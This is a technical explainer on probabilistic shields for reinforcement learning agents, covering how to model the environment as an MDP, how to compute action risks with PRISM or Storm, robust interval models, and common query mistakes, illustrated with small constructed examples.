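# Probabilistic shields with bounded risk, computed by probabilistic model checking

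## What a probabilistic shield is and why it accepts some risk

A probabilistic shield is software that sits between a decision-making agent and its environment and blocks actions that are too likely to lead to harm. The agent is usually trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually shifts towards those that earn more. This can be dangerous because the agent has to take an unfamiliar action to find out what it does, and even after training, it isn't guaranteed to avoid harmful actions.

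The shield needs a model of the environment to evaluate an action before the agent takes it. The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and, for each action in a state, a probability distribution over next states. The agent chooses actions according to a policy, which may be randomized and may depend on the whole history, not just the current state.

The shield enforces a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which introduced shields to reinforcement learning, defines it more exactly as a property that every violating run breaks after finitely many steps, with no way to repair the violation later. "The tank never holds less than one litre" is a safety property. So is "an opened valve stays open for at least three seconds", although checking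 it takes some memory of the past. Builders add that memory to the state, so that enforcing any safety property means avoiding a set of bad states.

Without a shield, the agent observes the state and picks an action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, and the loop repeats. A shield can enter this loop at two points. In pre-shielding, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to pick from. In post-shielding, which they call post-posed shielding, the agent picks an action first, and the shield either passes it on or replaces it with another.

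The difference matters mostly for learning. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview by several of the method's originators, point out that some common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. Pre-shielding is easy with such a version but can be awkward without one. Post-shielding works with almost any agent, including one with a finished policy that won't be retrained, but it makes it unclear which action the reward belongs to, since the agent chose one action and the environment responded to another. Könighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action that the environment executed. Alshiekh and colleagues also considered punishing the blocked action, or giving it the reward its replacement earned. In both cases the trained agent may keep choosing unsafe actions, so the shield has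 to stay in place after training.

Choosing a pre-shield or a post-shield makes little difference to the risk calculation. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) convert one into the other in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. The pre-shield lists exactly the choices that the corresponding post-shield would leave unchanged.

### The risk of a state and the risk of an action

How dangerous an action is depends on what the agent does afterwards, and a shield cannot know that, least of all while the agent is still learning. The usual solution is to assume the safest possible behaviour from the next step on. The minimal risk V(s) is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from state s, over an unlimited run:

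V(s) = min over policies π of Pr(violation, starting in s and following π)

The action risk Q(s,a) is the probability of a violation if the agent takes action a in s and then always acts as safely as it can. It is an average of the minimal risks of the next states s′, weighted by the probability P(s,a,s′) that the action leads there:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s,a,s′) · V(s′), summed over s′

Many shields count only violations within a fixed number of future steps, the horizon k. The risk of an action within k steps follows from the risks of its successors within k − 1 steps, and the minimal risk of a state within k steps is the risk of its safest action:

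Q_k(s,a) = Σ P(s,a,s′) · V_(k−1)(s′), summed over s′

V_k(s) = min over actions a of Q_k(s,a)

Bad states have risk 1 at every horizon, and all other states have V_0 = 0. Notation varies between papers. For example, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses the highest achievable probability of staying safe, which is one minus the risk.

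The junction model is a small MDP constructed for illustration, not a published result. A robot stands at a junction and has to reach a goal without crashing. It can wait, take the road or enter an aisle. Once in the aisle, it can only cross.

| State | Action | Next state (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | Wait | Junction (0.99), crash (0.01) |
| Junction | Take the road | Goal (0.95), crash (0.05) |
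| Junction | Enter the aisle | Aisle (1) |
| Aisle | Cross | Goal (0.7), crash (0.3) |

Goal and crash are final. The road has an action risk of 0.05, read directly from the table. Entering the aisle has a risk of 0.3, because the crossing is then unavoidable. If the robot waits, it crashes at once with probability 0.01 and is otherwise back at the junction, where its safest action is to take the road. Waiting therefore has a risk of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595, so the minimal risk at the junction is 0.05. Over a one-step horizon, however, the aisle is safest, with a risk of 0, because no crash can happen on the way in.

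### What a classical shield guarantees

The earliest shields involved no probabilities. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the environment as an opponent in a game that can produce any outcome possible in the model, however unlikely. An algorithm finds all the states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the opponent does. A classical shield allows an action only if every possible outcome is one of these states.

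Their example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. Once the valve is opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The finished shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, well before the tank is full, because at 94 litres three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank before the valve could be closed.

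A shield of this kind guarantees that no violation occurs, whichever policy the agent follows, and that the shield never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Alshiekh and colleagues call these guarantees correctness and minimum interference, and they prove both relative to the model. When the shield blocks an action, that action would have left a nonzero chance of a violation in some environment consistent with the model, no matter what the agent did next. These guarantees apply to the case of zero risk. Heck and colleagues show that for any acceptable risk strictly between 0 and 1, there are some MDPs in which no shield can provide both.

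A classical shield allows no action at the junction. The standard algorithm, as Könighofer and colleagues describe it, works backwards from the bad states. It marks a state as dangerous if every action there has at least one possible outcome that is bad or already marked, and it repeats this until nothing changes. In the first round it marks the aisle, where the only action may end in a crash. In the second round it marks the junction, because waiting and taking the road can both lead to a crash and the third action leads to the aisle. Only the goal is left as a safe state. The shield treats a 1% chance of a crash the same as a 30% chance.

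When no action is perfectly safe, a shield can instead allow the safest ones. Heck and colleagues extend the classical shield this way, allowing only actions that leave the minimal risk unchanged. At the junction, the only such action is taking the road. The robot can now move, but it has no choice of action, and the shield forbids waiting even though waiting would raise the risk by less than one percentage point.

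The junction is deliberately extreme, but real systems raise the same difficulty. Könighofer and colleagues cite sensors and actuators, which fail rarely but sometimes with catastrophic results. A model in which they never fail is too optimistic, but if the model lets them fail at any moment, the shield permits almost no actions.

Requiring zero risk can reduce reward even where zero risk is attainable. The same overview describes a simulated drone that delivers a package among buildings while the wind, with a probability of 5%, pushes it off course. Könighofer and colleagues trained the drone with no shield and with shields that limited the risk over 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Violations fell as the limit got stricter. However, the drones under the two shields that tolerated some risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one under the zero-risk shield,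 which flew all the way round the buildings. A plausible explanation is that these two shields blocked the worst routes, which left less to explore, but still let the drone use the gap between the buildings. This is one small grid world with a hand-made wind, so the numbers do not carry over to other settings.

### Blocking only the riskiest actions

Probabilistic shields go back to a paper that Nils Jansen, Bettina Könighofer, Sebastian Junges and Roderick Bloem first posted in 2018 as *Shielded Decision-Making in MDPs*. Alexandru Serban joined as an author of the later version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), which they presented at the CONCUR conference the same year as *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*. They start from the premise that complete safety is often unattainable, and that insisting on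 it keeps the agent from learning much about its environment. So they compute the risk of every action the agent could take and block only those that are too risky.

Jansen and colleagues observe that in some states every action is dangerous, so a fixed limit on risk might block them all. Their shield instead compares each action's risk with that of the safest action available in the same state, which is always allowed. At the junction, the aisle is six times as risky as the road, while waiting is only about a fifth riskier than the road. A shield of this type can block the aisle and let the robot choose between waiting and taking the road. However, it doesn't provide the classical guarantee for the whole run, because a series of individually acceptable actions can add up to a large risk.

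Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) arrived at much the same design in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, independently according to Jansen and colleagues. Their agent is a car that has to turn left at a junction without traffic lights. For each state and action, they compute the highest achievable probability of completing the turn without a collision, and they allow the action if that probability exceeds a fixed threshold, which they set to 0.9999. If no action exceeds the threshold, the car takes the safest one. They compute the probability over an unlimited number of steps, whereas Jansen and colleagues look a limited number of steps ahead.

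In 10,000 simulated turns with another car and a pedestrian present, the shielded agent had no collisions. An ordinary learning agent collided in 0.96% of its turns but finished them faster, averaging about 22 time steps against the shielded agent's 28. Bouton and colleagues rightly caution that more simulations might produce collisions. Even a car with twice the permitted failure rate would get through 10,000 turns without a collision about one time in seven.

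### Where the probabilities come from

That last calculation shows why a builder would avoid estimating small risks by simulation. If an action causes a crash once in 10,000 runs, then 10,000 runs contain one crash on average, and often none or three. A simulation also measures the risk of only the policy it runs, whereas V and Q refer to the safest of all policies, which the builder would have to find first.

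Probabilistic model checking avoids both problems. The user writes a model and states the property in temporal logic, a formal language. A tool such as PRISM or Storm then constructs all the reachable states and solves the equations that connect their risks. This calculation weights rare events by their probability and also gives the minimum risk over policies. With the common iterative methods, the results are exact only up to a tolerance, though people often call them exact to distinguish them from simulation estimates. According to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*, iteration stops by default when successive approximations differ by less than one part in a million. For most shields, the resulting error is small compared with the error in the model.

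A shield's safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. Suppose the road in the junction model really leads to a crash with probability 0.15. However precisely the tool calculates, it will still return 0.05, and the shield will still allow the robot to proceed. More accurate probabilities would not fix every problem. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield may keep a car out of every state labelled "collision", but it cannot ensure that the vision system has correctly recognised the object ahead. Often there is no complete model. Brorholt and colleagues point out that a typical reinforcement learning problem does not come with known transition probabilities, and their method estimates them while the agent learns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) try to obtain long-range safety without a complete model.

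Anyone who builds a probabilistic shield therefore starts with the model, deciding which parts of the world it includes and where its probabilities come from. The builder then chooses a blocking rule, which can set a fixed limit or compare each action with the safest alternative, and a threshold for that rule. Small changes in the threshold can matter. With a fixed limit of 0.055, the robot at the junction may only take the road, while with 0.06 it may also wait. The horizon can matter even more, since a shield that looks one step ahead rates the aisle as the best of the three choices. Finally, the builder decides when to compute the risks. Jansen and colleagues computed them beforehand and stored the results in a lookup table. The alternative is to compute them while the agent runs, only for the states it may reach soon, but then the computation has to finish before the agent needs the results.

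## Building the safety model

A safety model starts with a list of unsafe states. For robots that share a floor, it usually contains every state in which two robots occupy the same place. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) expresses this for a small grid as a temporal-logic formula requiring that the robot's coordinates never equal those of another agent. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses a reach-avoid property, which requires the agent to reach a target and to avoid the unsafe states until it does. A run that never reaches the target counts as a failure under this property, whereas under plain avoidance a robot that stays in a safe corner forever has a risk of zero.

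In the junction model, the list contains only the crash state, and the rest of the model fits in a four-row table. Real tasks have far more detail, and a model checker has to check every combination of the details that the builder keeps. The builder's next step is therefore to remove whatever has no effect on safety.

### Keeping only what affects safety

Jansen and colleagues start from a map of places and the paths between them. One agent learns and has a shield. The others move on their own, and the paper calls them adversaries, though they may simply be other vehicles doing their work. Each state of the resulting safety-relevant MDP records where every agent is and whose turn it is to move. On its turn, the learning agent picks a path and arrives at the other end with certainty. The other agents then each take a turn moving along a random path before the learning agent moves again. All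 the randomness in the model comes from their moves. The learning agent chooses actions only in the states where it has the turn, called decision states, so the shield needs action risks only for those states.

With V places and m other agents, the model has at most V^(m+1) × (m+1) states. For 20 places and two other agents, the limit is 20³ × 3 = 24,000 states, which is small for a model checker.

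The number stays this low because the model leaves out rewards. Jansen and colleagues tested their shields on the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the agent collects dots, and on a warehouse, where it collects packages. Each item gives a reward only once, so a model that predicts rewards has to record which items are left, and n items multiply the number of states by 2^n. Ten packages turn the 24,000 states into about 25 million, and thirty turn them into about 26 trillion. None of this information helps predict collisions. For one PAC-MAN maze, the safety-relevant MDP has about 10^12 states, while the full model has 10^50. The agent still receives the rewards while it learns, but the shield ignores them.

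Omitting a detail of the full task is exact only if the states merged into one state of the safety model are all safe or all unsafe, and each action has the same probability of leading from any of them to a given state of the safety model. Package locations normally meet this condition, but not if a loaded forklift needs longer to brake or if other drivers head for the shelves that still hold packages. The builder then has to keep that detail or accept some error.

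Taking turns is also a simplification. If two forklifts swap places in a narrow corridor, a model that moved both at once and compared only their new positions would miss the collision. With turns, the first forklift to move enters the other's place, and the model records a crash. However, the model also records a false crash whenever a forklift drives into a place that the other is about to leave.

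In the model that Könighofer and colleagues use for online shielding, an agent picks a whole task, such as driving to the end of a corridor, and carries it out move by move. The state therefore also includes each agent's remaining moves, and the learning agent makes a decision only when it is its turn and it has no moves left. On their example grid, this happens only at six corners and crossings. The state is larger, but the shield has fewer decisions to check and more time between them.

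### Modelling the other agents

Once the other agents move at random, the model needs a probability for each of their moves. Jansen and colleagues watch each agent on small training maps and count what it does. They don't keep separate counts for every position of the robot. Instead, they divide the map into zones as the other agent would see them, such as near or far, north or south, and east or west. If h(e,c) is the number of times the agent took path e while the robot was in zone c, then the probability that it takes path e from place v is

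B(v,c)(e) = h(e,c) / Σ h(e′,c), summed over all paths e′ that leave v

As a constructed example, suppose a forklift came to a crossing 40 times while the robot was near and to the north-east. The forklift went south 28 times, east 8 times and west 4 times. In the model, these moves have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

Zones greatly reduce the amount of data needed. On a map with 100 places, the builder would otherwise need up to 100 sets of counts for each place the forklift can be in, but needs only eight with the zones above. Because zones describe relative positions, Jansen and colleagues can also reuse a behaviour model on a new map. But they have to assume that the forklift reacts the same way to any robot position within a zone. This assumption fails if, for example, a driver yields at two metres but not at five, and both distances count as near.

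The counts also leave out what an agent did earlier. A forklift on its way to the exit probably chooses differently at a crossing from one that has just arrived, and the model averages over the two. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge that cooperative or truly hostile agents may respond to more than the model contains, but they leave such behaviour out of scope. People also adapt. If drivers learn that a shielded robot always gives way, they may start to cut in front of it, and the old counts will then understate the risk.

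The forklift in the example never went north, so the model gives that move a probability of 0 and the shield ignores it. Forty observations are too few to justify this, because a forklift that goes north once in 50 visits on average has a 45% chance of not doing so in 40. A common remedy is to add a small number to every count. Adding one to the count for each of the four directions gives the move north a probability of 1/44, or about 0.023.

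### The junction model as a PRISM file

PRISM has its own modelling language, which Storm can also read. For large maps, Jansen and colleagues use a script to generate the files. The junction model needs only a few lines:

```
mdp

const double p = 0.01;     // crash probability of one wait

module robot
  // 0 = junction, 1 = aisle, 2 = goal, 3 = crash
  s : [0..3] init 0;

  [wait]  s=0  -> 1-p:(s'=0) + p:(s'=3);
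  [road]  s=0  -> 0.95:(s'=2) + 0.05:(s'=3);
  [enter] s=0  -> 1:(s'=1);
  [cross] s=1  -> 0.7:(s'=2) + 0.3:(s'=3);
  [stop]  s>=2 -> 1:(s'=s);  // goal and crash are final
endmodule

label "crash" = (s=3);       // the unsafe state
```

Each line with an arrow describes one action. The condition on the left determines where the action is available, and the right side lists the outcomes with their probabilities, where s' is the new value of s. Three actions are available when s=0, so the junction is a decision state. The aisle has only one action, so a shield has nothing to block there. A second robot would have its own module and position variable, and the conditions in both modules would check a shared variable that records whose turn it is.

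### Requirements that need memory

The label in this file marks a single bad state, which isn't enough for a rule such as "never enter room B after room A". A cleaning robot might need this rule if it could carry dirt from room A to room B. Entering room B is unsafe only if the robot has already been in room A, so no set of positions captures the rule.

The standard solution is to combine the MDP with a finite automaton, a small machine that reads the run state by state and detects when a violation has occurred. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) also uses this method. For the rule about the two rooms, the automaton needs three states: "A not yet visited", "A visited" and "violated". Entering A moves it to "A visited", and entering B after that moves it to "violated", where it stays. Each state of the combined model, called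 the product, pairs a state of the MDP with a state of the automaton. Avoiding "violated" in the product is the same as obeying the rule in the original MDP.

In a small constructed case, the robot starts in a hall. If it turns left, it ends up in room A with probability 0.9 and in room B with probability 0.1, and from either room it can only return to the hall. The product splits the hall in two:

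| State in the product | Turning left leads to |
|---|---|
| Hall, A not yet visited | Room A (0.9), room B (0.1) |
| Hall, A visited | Room A (0.9), violated (0.1) |

Turning left therefore has a one-step risk of 0 on the robot's first trip and 0.1 once it has been in A. A shield based only on the robot's position could not distinguish these cases. In PRISM, the builder can add this memory by hand as a true-or-false variable that becomes true when the robot enters A.

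The product has at most three times as many states as the original MDP, which is manageable for one rule. Ten independent rules of this kind need ten such variables, which can multiply the number of states by up to 2^10, as ten packages would.

### What a wrong probability can do

A model with the right states can still have the wrong numbers. Suppose that waiting at the junction really leads to a crash with probability 0.03, while the file has 0.01. Over three steps, the safest plan after a first wait is to wait once more and then enter the aisle, because the dangerous crossing falls outside the horizon. The three-step risk of waiting is therefore the risk of crashing during one of two waits:

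Q_3 with the file's value: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199

Q_3 with the true value: 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0591

The road has a risk of 0.05 either way. A shield that relies on the file will rank waiting as safest by a wide margin, although the road is safer. The order changes when the crash probability of a single wait passes about 0.025.

Jansen and colleagues warn that model errors accumulate as the horizon grows. Here, an error of 0.02 in a single wait grows to 0.039 over two waits and 0.167 over ten.

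How many waits would someone have to observe to tell the two rates apart? Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin η around an observed frequency:

η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

Here N is the number of observations and δ is the accepted chance that the true probability lies outside the margin. The two rates are 0.02 apart, so a margin of 0.01 is narrow enough to separate them. With δ = 0.05, this margin requires ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 waits.

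That figure is pessimistic, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every probability and is therefore loose for rare events. If the true rate must be either 0.01 or 0.03, about 530 waits are enough. They would produce around five crashes on average at the lower rate and sixteen at the higher. Choosing the higher rate whenever there are ten or more crashes gives the wrong answer less than 5% of the time, whichever rate is true. Since even this smaller test involves several crashes, the data would have to come from a simulator or existing logs.

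A builder who wants all the estimates in a model to hold at once needs more observations. Galesloot and colleagues divide δ equally among the transitions. For a million transitions, the Hoeffding calculation then gives about 87,500 observations instead of 18,400. This is less than five times as many, but the builder needs them for every action in every state.

### Using ranges instead of single numbers

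With limited data, a builder can put the uncertainty into the model. An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. A robust shield then assumes the worst distribution that fits the ranges:

Q_k(s,a) = max over allowed P of Σ P(s′) · V_(k−1)(s′), summed over s′

V_k(s) is still the minimum over actions, so the agent acts as safely as possible against the worst probabilities. One can find the worst distribution by starting every outcome at its lower limit and giving the remaining probability to the riskiest outcomes first. Suppose an action at the junction leads to a crash with probability 0.01 to 0.04, to the aisle with 0.1 to 0.3 and to the goal with 0.6 to 0.9. The worst case is 0.04, 0.3 and 0.66, and the risk over an unlimited run is 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.13. Galesloot and colleagues report that PRISM and Storm both support this calculation for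 interval MDPs.

How the builder derives the ranges can matter as much as the data. If five of 500 observed waits end in a crash, Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 0.071 for the crash probability. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, is based on the exact distribution of the count and gives 0.023. If the road's risk is known to be exactly 0.05, the worst-case three-step risk of waiting is 0.117 with Hoeffding's limit, more than twice the road's risk, and 0.046 with the Clopper–Pearson limit, slightly below the road's risk.

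No amount of data can prove that a transition doesn't exist. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the builder knows which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. Galesloot and colleagues make the first assumption, which is reasonable for a board game but harder to defend for a warehouse with people in it.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared robust shields with shields built from plain estimates, in two variants each of three simulated environments. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action from a simulator. With few or moderate numbers of samples, the shields built from plain estimates often missed the required level of safety, while the robust shields met it. Reward under the robust shields was lower with few samples and approached the result for a known model as the number of samples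 grew. In one PAC-MAN variant, the probability ranges estimated from small samples were so wide that no shield could satisfy the requirement. Each measurement covered only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, which is too few to confirm a small risk directly. Stronger support comes from the proof that robust shields keep to the limit whenever the true probabilities lie within the ranges.

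Galesloot and colleagues study the case where the builder has a fixed set of recorded runs and can't collect more. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action their shield allows has a true risk below the chosen limit, provided the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards and every state has at least one such action. They then used the shield to restrict algorithms that improve an existing policy from recorded data, with 1,000 repetitions on each of four benchmarks. The shield helped most when data was scarce. In the biggest benchmark, a simplified PAC-MAN with about 118,000 states, the average reward of the ten worst shielded runs was higher than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. The experiments measured only reward, from which they infer safety because unsafe states carry a penalty.

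In some benchmarks, more data made the shielded version of the original policy worse. The added data narrowed the ranges and lowered the worst-case risks, so more actions passed the fixed limit, which can be too loose for narrow ranges even if it suits wide ones.

In the method of Brorholt and colleagues, the agent starts with the set of possible transitions and estimates their probabilities during learning by counting the outcomes of its actions. After every 1,000 episodes, PRISM computes a new shield from the updated model. By default, the shield allows actions with a worst-case risk of at most 0.05 over 100 steps. If there are none, it allows actions whose risk is within 0.01 of the lowest available. The default probability ranges start from a prior guess and narrow with experience, but they have no statistical guarantee.

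An agent that may take only approved actions never finds out whether the others are safe. A robust shield makes this worse, because it blocks unfamiliar actions along with dangerous ones. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent pick a random action in 5% of steps, whether or not the shield allows it. When they removed this exception, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. With the exception, however, the shield can't guarantee safety during training.

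They ran every configuration 100 times. For each interval between updates, the table gives the share of unsafe episodes under the final policy, with the average reward in brackets. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 (default) | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding another plane | 12.9% (14.94) | 8.3% (14.89) | 7.0% (14.72) |
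| Ant passing a predator | 9.7% (−10.74) | 4.5% (5.27) | 4.0% (6.06) |
| Grid with sinkholes | 5.4% (78.71) | 3.6% (57.05) | 3.6% (57.93) |
| Choice between a safe and a risky road | 0.0% (5.12) | 0.0% (5.12) | 0.0% (5.12) |
| Checkpoints near a gravity well | 0.0% (−2.32) | 3.9% (8.27) | 8.2% (12.92) |

Near the gravity well, an agent without a shield earned 30.35 but had an unsafe episode 99.2% of the time. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, this fell to 4.5% and the agent earned 19.86. The default learned shield was about as safe, but the agent earned less than half as much, which is a fair measure of the reward lost in this environment by not knowing the true probabilities. Updating more often didn't reliably help. It made the aircraft and the ant less safe, and Brorholt and colleagues found no update interval that was best in every environment.

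The aircraft environment also shows that assuming the worst does not always produce the safest policy. The other plane moves at random, so good estimates take more data than in the other environments, and the shield mostly fell back on the least risky actions it could find. Early in training, the agent settled on a mediocre route, and frequent visits narrowed the ranges along it. Possibly safer alternatives kept wide ranges, which made them look worse, so the shield kept the agent on the mediocre route.

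## Computing the risk of each action with PRISM or Storm

Once the model is finished, the builder needs a risk for every action in every decision state. For a fixed horizon, the builder can compute these risks recursively with the earlier formulas for Q_k and V_k. The recursion starts from V_0, which is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 everywhere else. Each round extends the horizon by one step, first averaging the previous state risks to get the action risks, then taking the lowest action risk in each state as its new risk. Unsafe states keep the value 1, even if the model lets the agent leave them.

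In the junction model, the first round gives a risk of 0.01 for waiting, 0.05 for the road, and 0 for entering the aisle, because the aisle itself is not an unsafe state. After this round, the minimal risk is 0 at the junction and 0.3 in the aisle, where the robot has to cross. The second round uses these values, so entering the aisle has a risk of 0.3, while waiting still has a risk of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01. The minimal risk at the junction rises to 0.01, so in the third round the risk of waiting is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199.

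| Horizon k | Wait | Take the road | Enter the aisle | Minimal risk at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0199 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.0199 |
| Unlimited | 0.0595 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

Each round uses every transition in the model once, so the running time is proportional to k times the number of transitions. If four paths leave each place on the map with 20 places and two other agents, the model's 24,000 states have 96,000 transitions. Ten rounds then need 960,000 multiplications, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. The program has to keep in memory the model and two lists of state values, one for the previous round and one for the current round.

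The finished table holds one number for each action in each decision state. In this example, that is 8,000 × 4 = 32,000 numbers, or about 256 kilobytes at eight bytes each. The PAC-MAN model has 10^12 states, so storing a single value per state would take eight terabytes. Models of that size need shortcuts that avoid listing every state at once.

### Queries for states and actions

PRISM and Storm both run this recursion in response to a one-line query. For three steps, the query is:

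```
Pmin=? [ F<=3 "crash" ]
```

F stands for "eventually", "crash" is the label in the model file, and Pmin gives the lowest probability over all policies. According to PRISM's *The P operator*, the bound on F counts transitions. The query therefore computes V_3. Without the bound, the query covers a run of unlimited length.

PRISM returns only the value for the initial state by default, which here is 0.0199. It usually has to compute the values of all states anyway, and a filter prints them:

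```
filter(printall, Pmin=? [ F<=3 "crash" ])
```

This gives 0.0199 for the junction, 0.3 for the aisle, 0 for the goal and 1 for the crash. The "print" filter would omit the goal because, unlike "printall", it skips zeros.

These are the risks of states, and the shield needs the risks of actions. The three-step risk of an action depends on the two-step risks of its successors, so the bound in the query has to be one less than the horizon. This command prints V_2 and also exports the transitions and the list of states:

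```
prism junction.prism -pf 'filter(printall, Pmin=? [ F<=2 "crash" ])' -exportmodel out.tra,sta
```

The two-step risks are 0.01 for the junction, 0.3 for the aisle, 0 for the goal and 1 for the crash. In the exported transitions, waiting leads back to the junction with probability 0.99 and to the crash with probability 0.01. A small script multiplies each probability by the risk of the state it leads to and adds the results, so the risk of waiting is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199. For an unlimited run, the script uses the risks from the query without a step bound.

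Storm has a Python library, stormpy, that can do all of this in one program:

```
import stormpy

program = stormpy.parse_prism_program("junction.prism")
query = stormpy.parse_properties('Pmin=? [ F<=2 "crash" ]', program)
model = stormpy.build_model(program, query)
result = stormpy.model_checking(model, query[0])
assert result.result_for_all_states
V = list(result.get_values())

for state in model.states:
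    for action in state.actions:
        q = sum(t.value() * V[t.column] for t in action.transitions)
        print(state.id, action.id, q)
```

The program includes the "assert" line because, according to Storm's documentation, some algorithms do not return a value for every state. The program identifies states and actions only by number. Their names can be recovered by setting the library's options to keep variable values and action labels when it builds the model.

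In the turn-based model of Jansen and colleagues, each action leads to a single state, so the action's risk is that state's minimal risk and no averaging is needed.

For an interval MDP, a PRISM query must specify min or max twice, first for the policy and then for the probabilities within their ranges. A robust shield needs Pminmax, which combines the safest policy with the worst probabilities. Pminmin would assume the most favourable probabilities, which defeats the purpose of the ranges.

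### Mistakes that still produce plausible numbers

All of the following mistakes give a result between 0 and 1, so nothing in the output looks wrong.

With Pmax instead of Pmin, the three-step query returns 0.307 at the junction. This is the risk of the most dangerous plan, which is to wait once, enter the aisle and cross. Over an unlimited run, Pmax returns 1, because a robot that waits forever eventually crashes. Few people would type Pmax by accident, but a query with a threshold has the same effect:

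```
P<=0.02 [ F<=3 "crash" ]
```

This tests whether every policy keeps the robot's risk to 2%, not whether some policy does. According to Storm's *Properties*, Storm uses the maximum probability when the comparison is "less than" or "at most". The result is therefore false, although the safest policy has a risk of only 0.0199. Storm rejects the query P=? for MDPs, so the user has to choose between the minimum and the maximum.

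The probability of a violation is also easy to confuse with the probability of staying safe. The highest probability of avoiding a crash for three steps is 1 − 0.0199 = 0.9801, which the query Pmax=? [ G<=3 !"crash" ] computes, where G means "always" and the exclamation mark means "not". Switching from F to G also requires switching from Pmin to Pmax. Pmin with G gives 0.693, the chance of staying safe under the most dangerous policy. Worse, a shield that uses safety probabilities as if they were risks will rank the most dangerous actions as the safest.

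*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) uses φ for the safety property, but its formula for the risk of an action contains the minimal probability of φ where it should contain the minimal probability of violating φ. The paper's explanation in words and its example query are correct. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives the same definition with ¬φ ("not φ"), which removes the ambiguity.

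The horizon can easily be off by one. If the script above uses V_3 instead of V_2, it computes four-step risks and gives waiting a risk of 0.0297 instead of 0.0199. A horizon that is too short can hide a hazard. For example, using V_0 when computing two-step risks gives the aisle a risk of 0 instead of 0.3. Writing F<3 instead of F<=3 also loses a step. A simple check is to compare the lowest action risk in each state with a direct query for the full horizon. At the junction, the lowest of the three action risks is 0.0199, which matches V_3.

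Papers differ in where they start counting the steps of the horizon. Pranger and Könighofer count the action itself as the first step, as do Rieder and colleagues. Jansen and colleagues define the risk of an action as the risk of the state that follows it, so if their ten-step horizon starts at that state, it covers eleven transitions including the action. A transition may also be less than a full round of movement. In a turn-based model with two other agents, the robot moves once every three transitions, so a bound of 9 covers only three of its moves.

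Finally, the model may contain a deadlock, a state with no outgoing transition. PRISM prints a warning and, by default, adds a transition from the state back to itself. If the builder forgot the line for crossing the aisle, the robot would stay in the aisle forever without crashing, and PRISM would compute a risk of 0 for entering it at every horizon. The warning is easy to miss in a long log, but the query filter(print, "deadlock") lists the affected states.

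### When value iteration stops too early

With a fixed horizon, the recursion ends after k rounds and the only error comes from rounding. An unlimited run has no last round, so the usual method, value iteration, repeats the same recursion until the values hardly change. V_k counts only violations in the first k steps, so it can never exceed V. The values therefore approach V from below and are too low if the iteration stops too early. This error is dangerous for a shield because it makes risky actions look safer than they are.

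The risks at the junction converge quickly. The minimal risk is about 0.049 after six rounds and exactly 0.05 after seven, when taking the road becomes safer than waiting. The risk of waiting reaches its final value of 0.0595 one round later.

Value iteration can stop too early on models with slow processes. In another constructed example, a robot parks on a ramp. In each step, it rolls off and crashes with probability 0.0000005, somebody collects it with the same probability, and otherwise it stays. The two endings are equally likely, so the true risk is 0.5. The first round of value iteration raises the computed risk from 0 to 0.0000005. If the program is set to stop once a round changes the values by less than one millionth, it stops after this round and reports almost no risk.

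PRISM's default test divides the change by the value, which helps but doesn't solve the problem. On the ramp, this test would stop after about 693,000 iterations and give a wrong risk of 0.25. By default, PRISM reports an error if it reaches 10,000 iterations, but a user who responds by raising this limit far enough will get that wrong risk.

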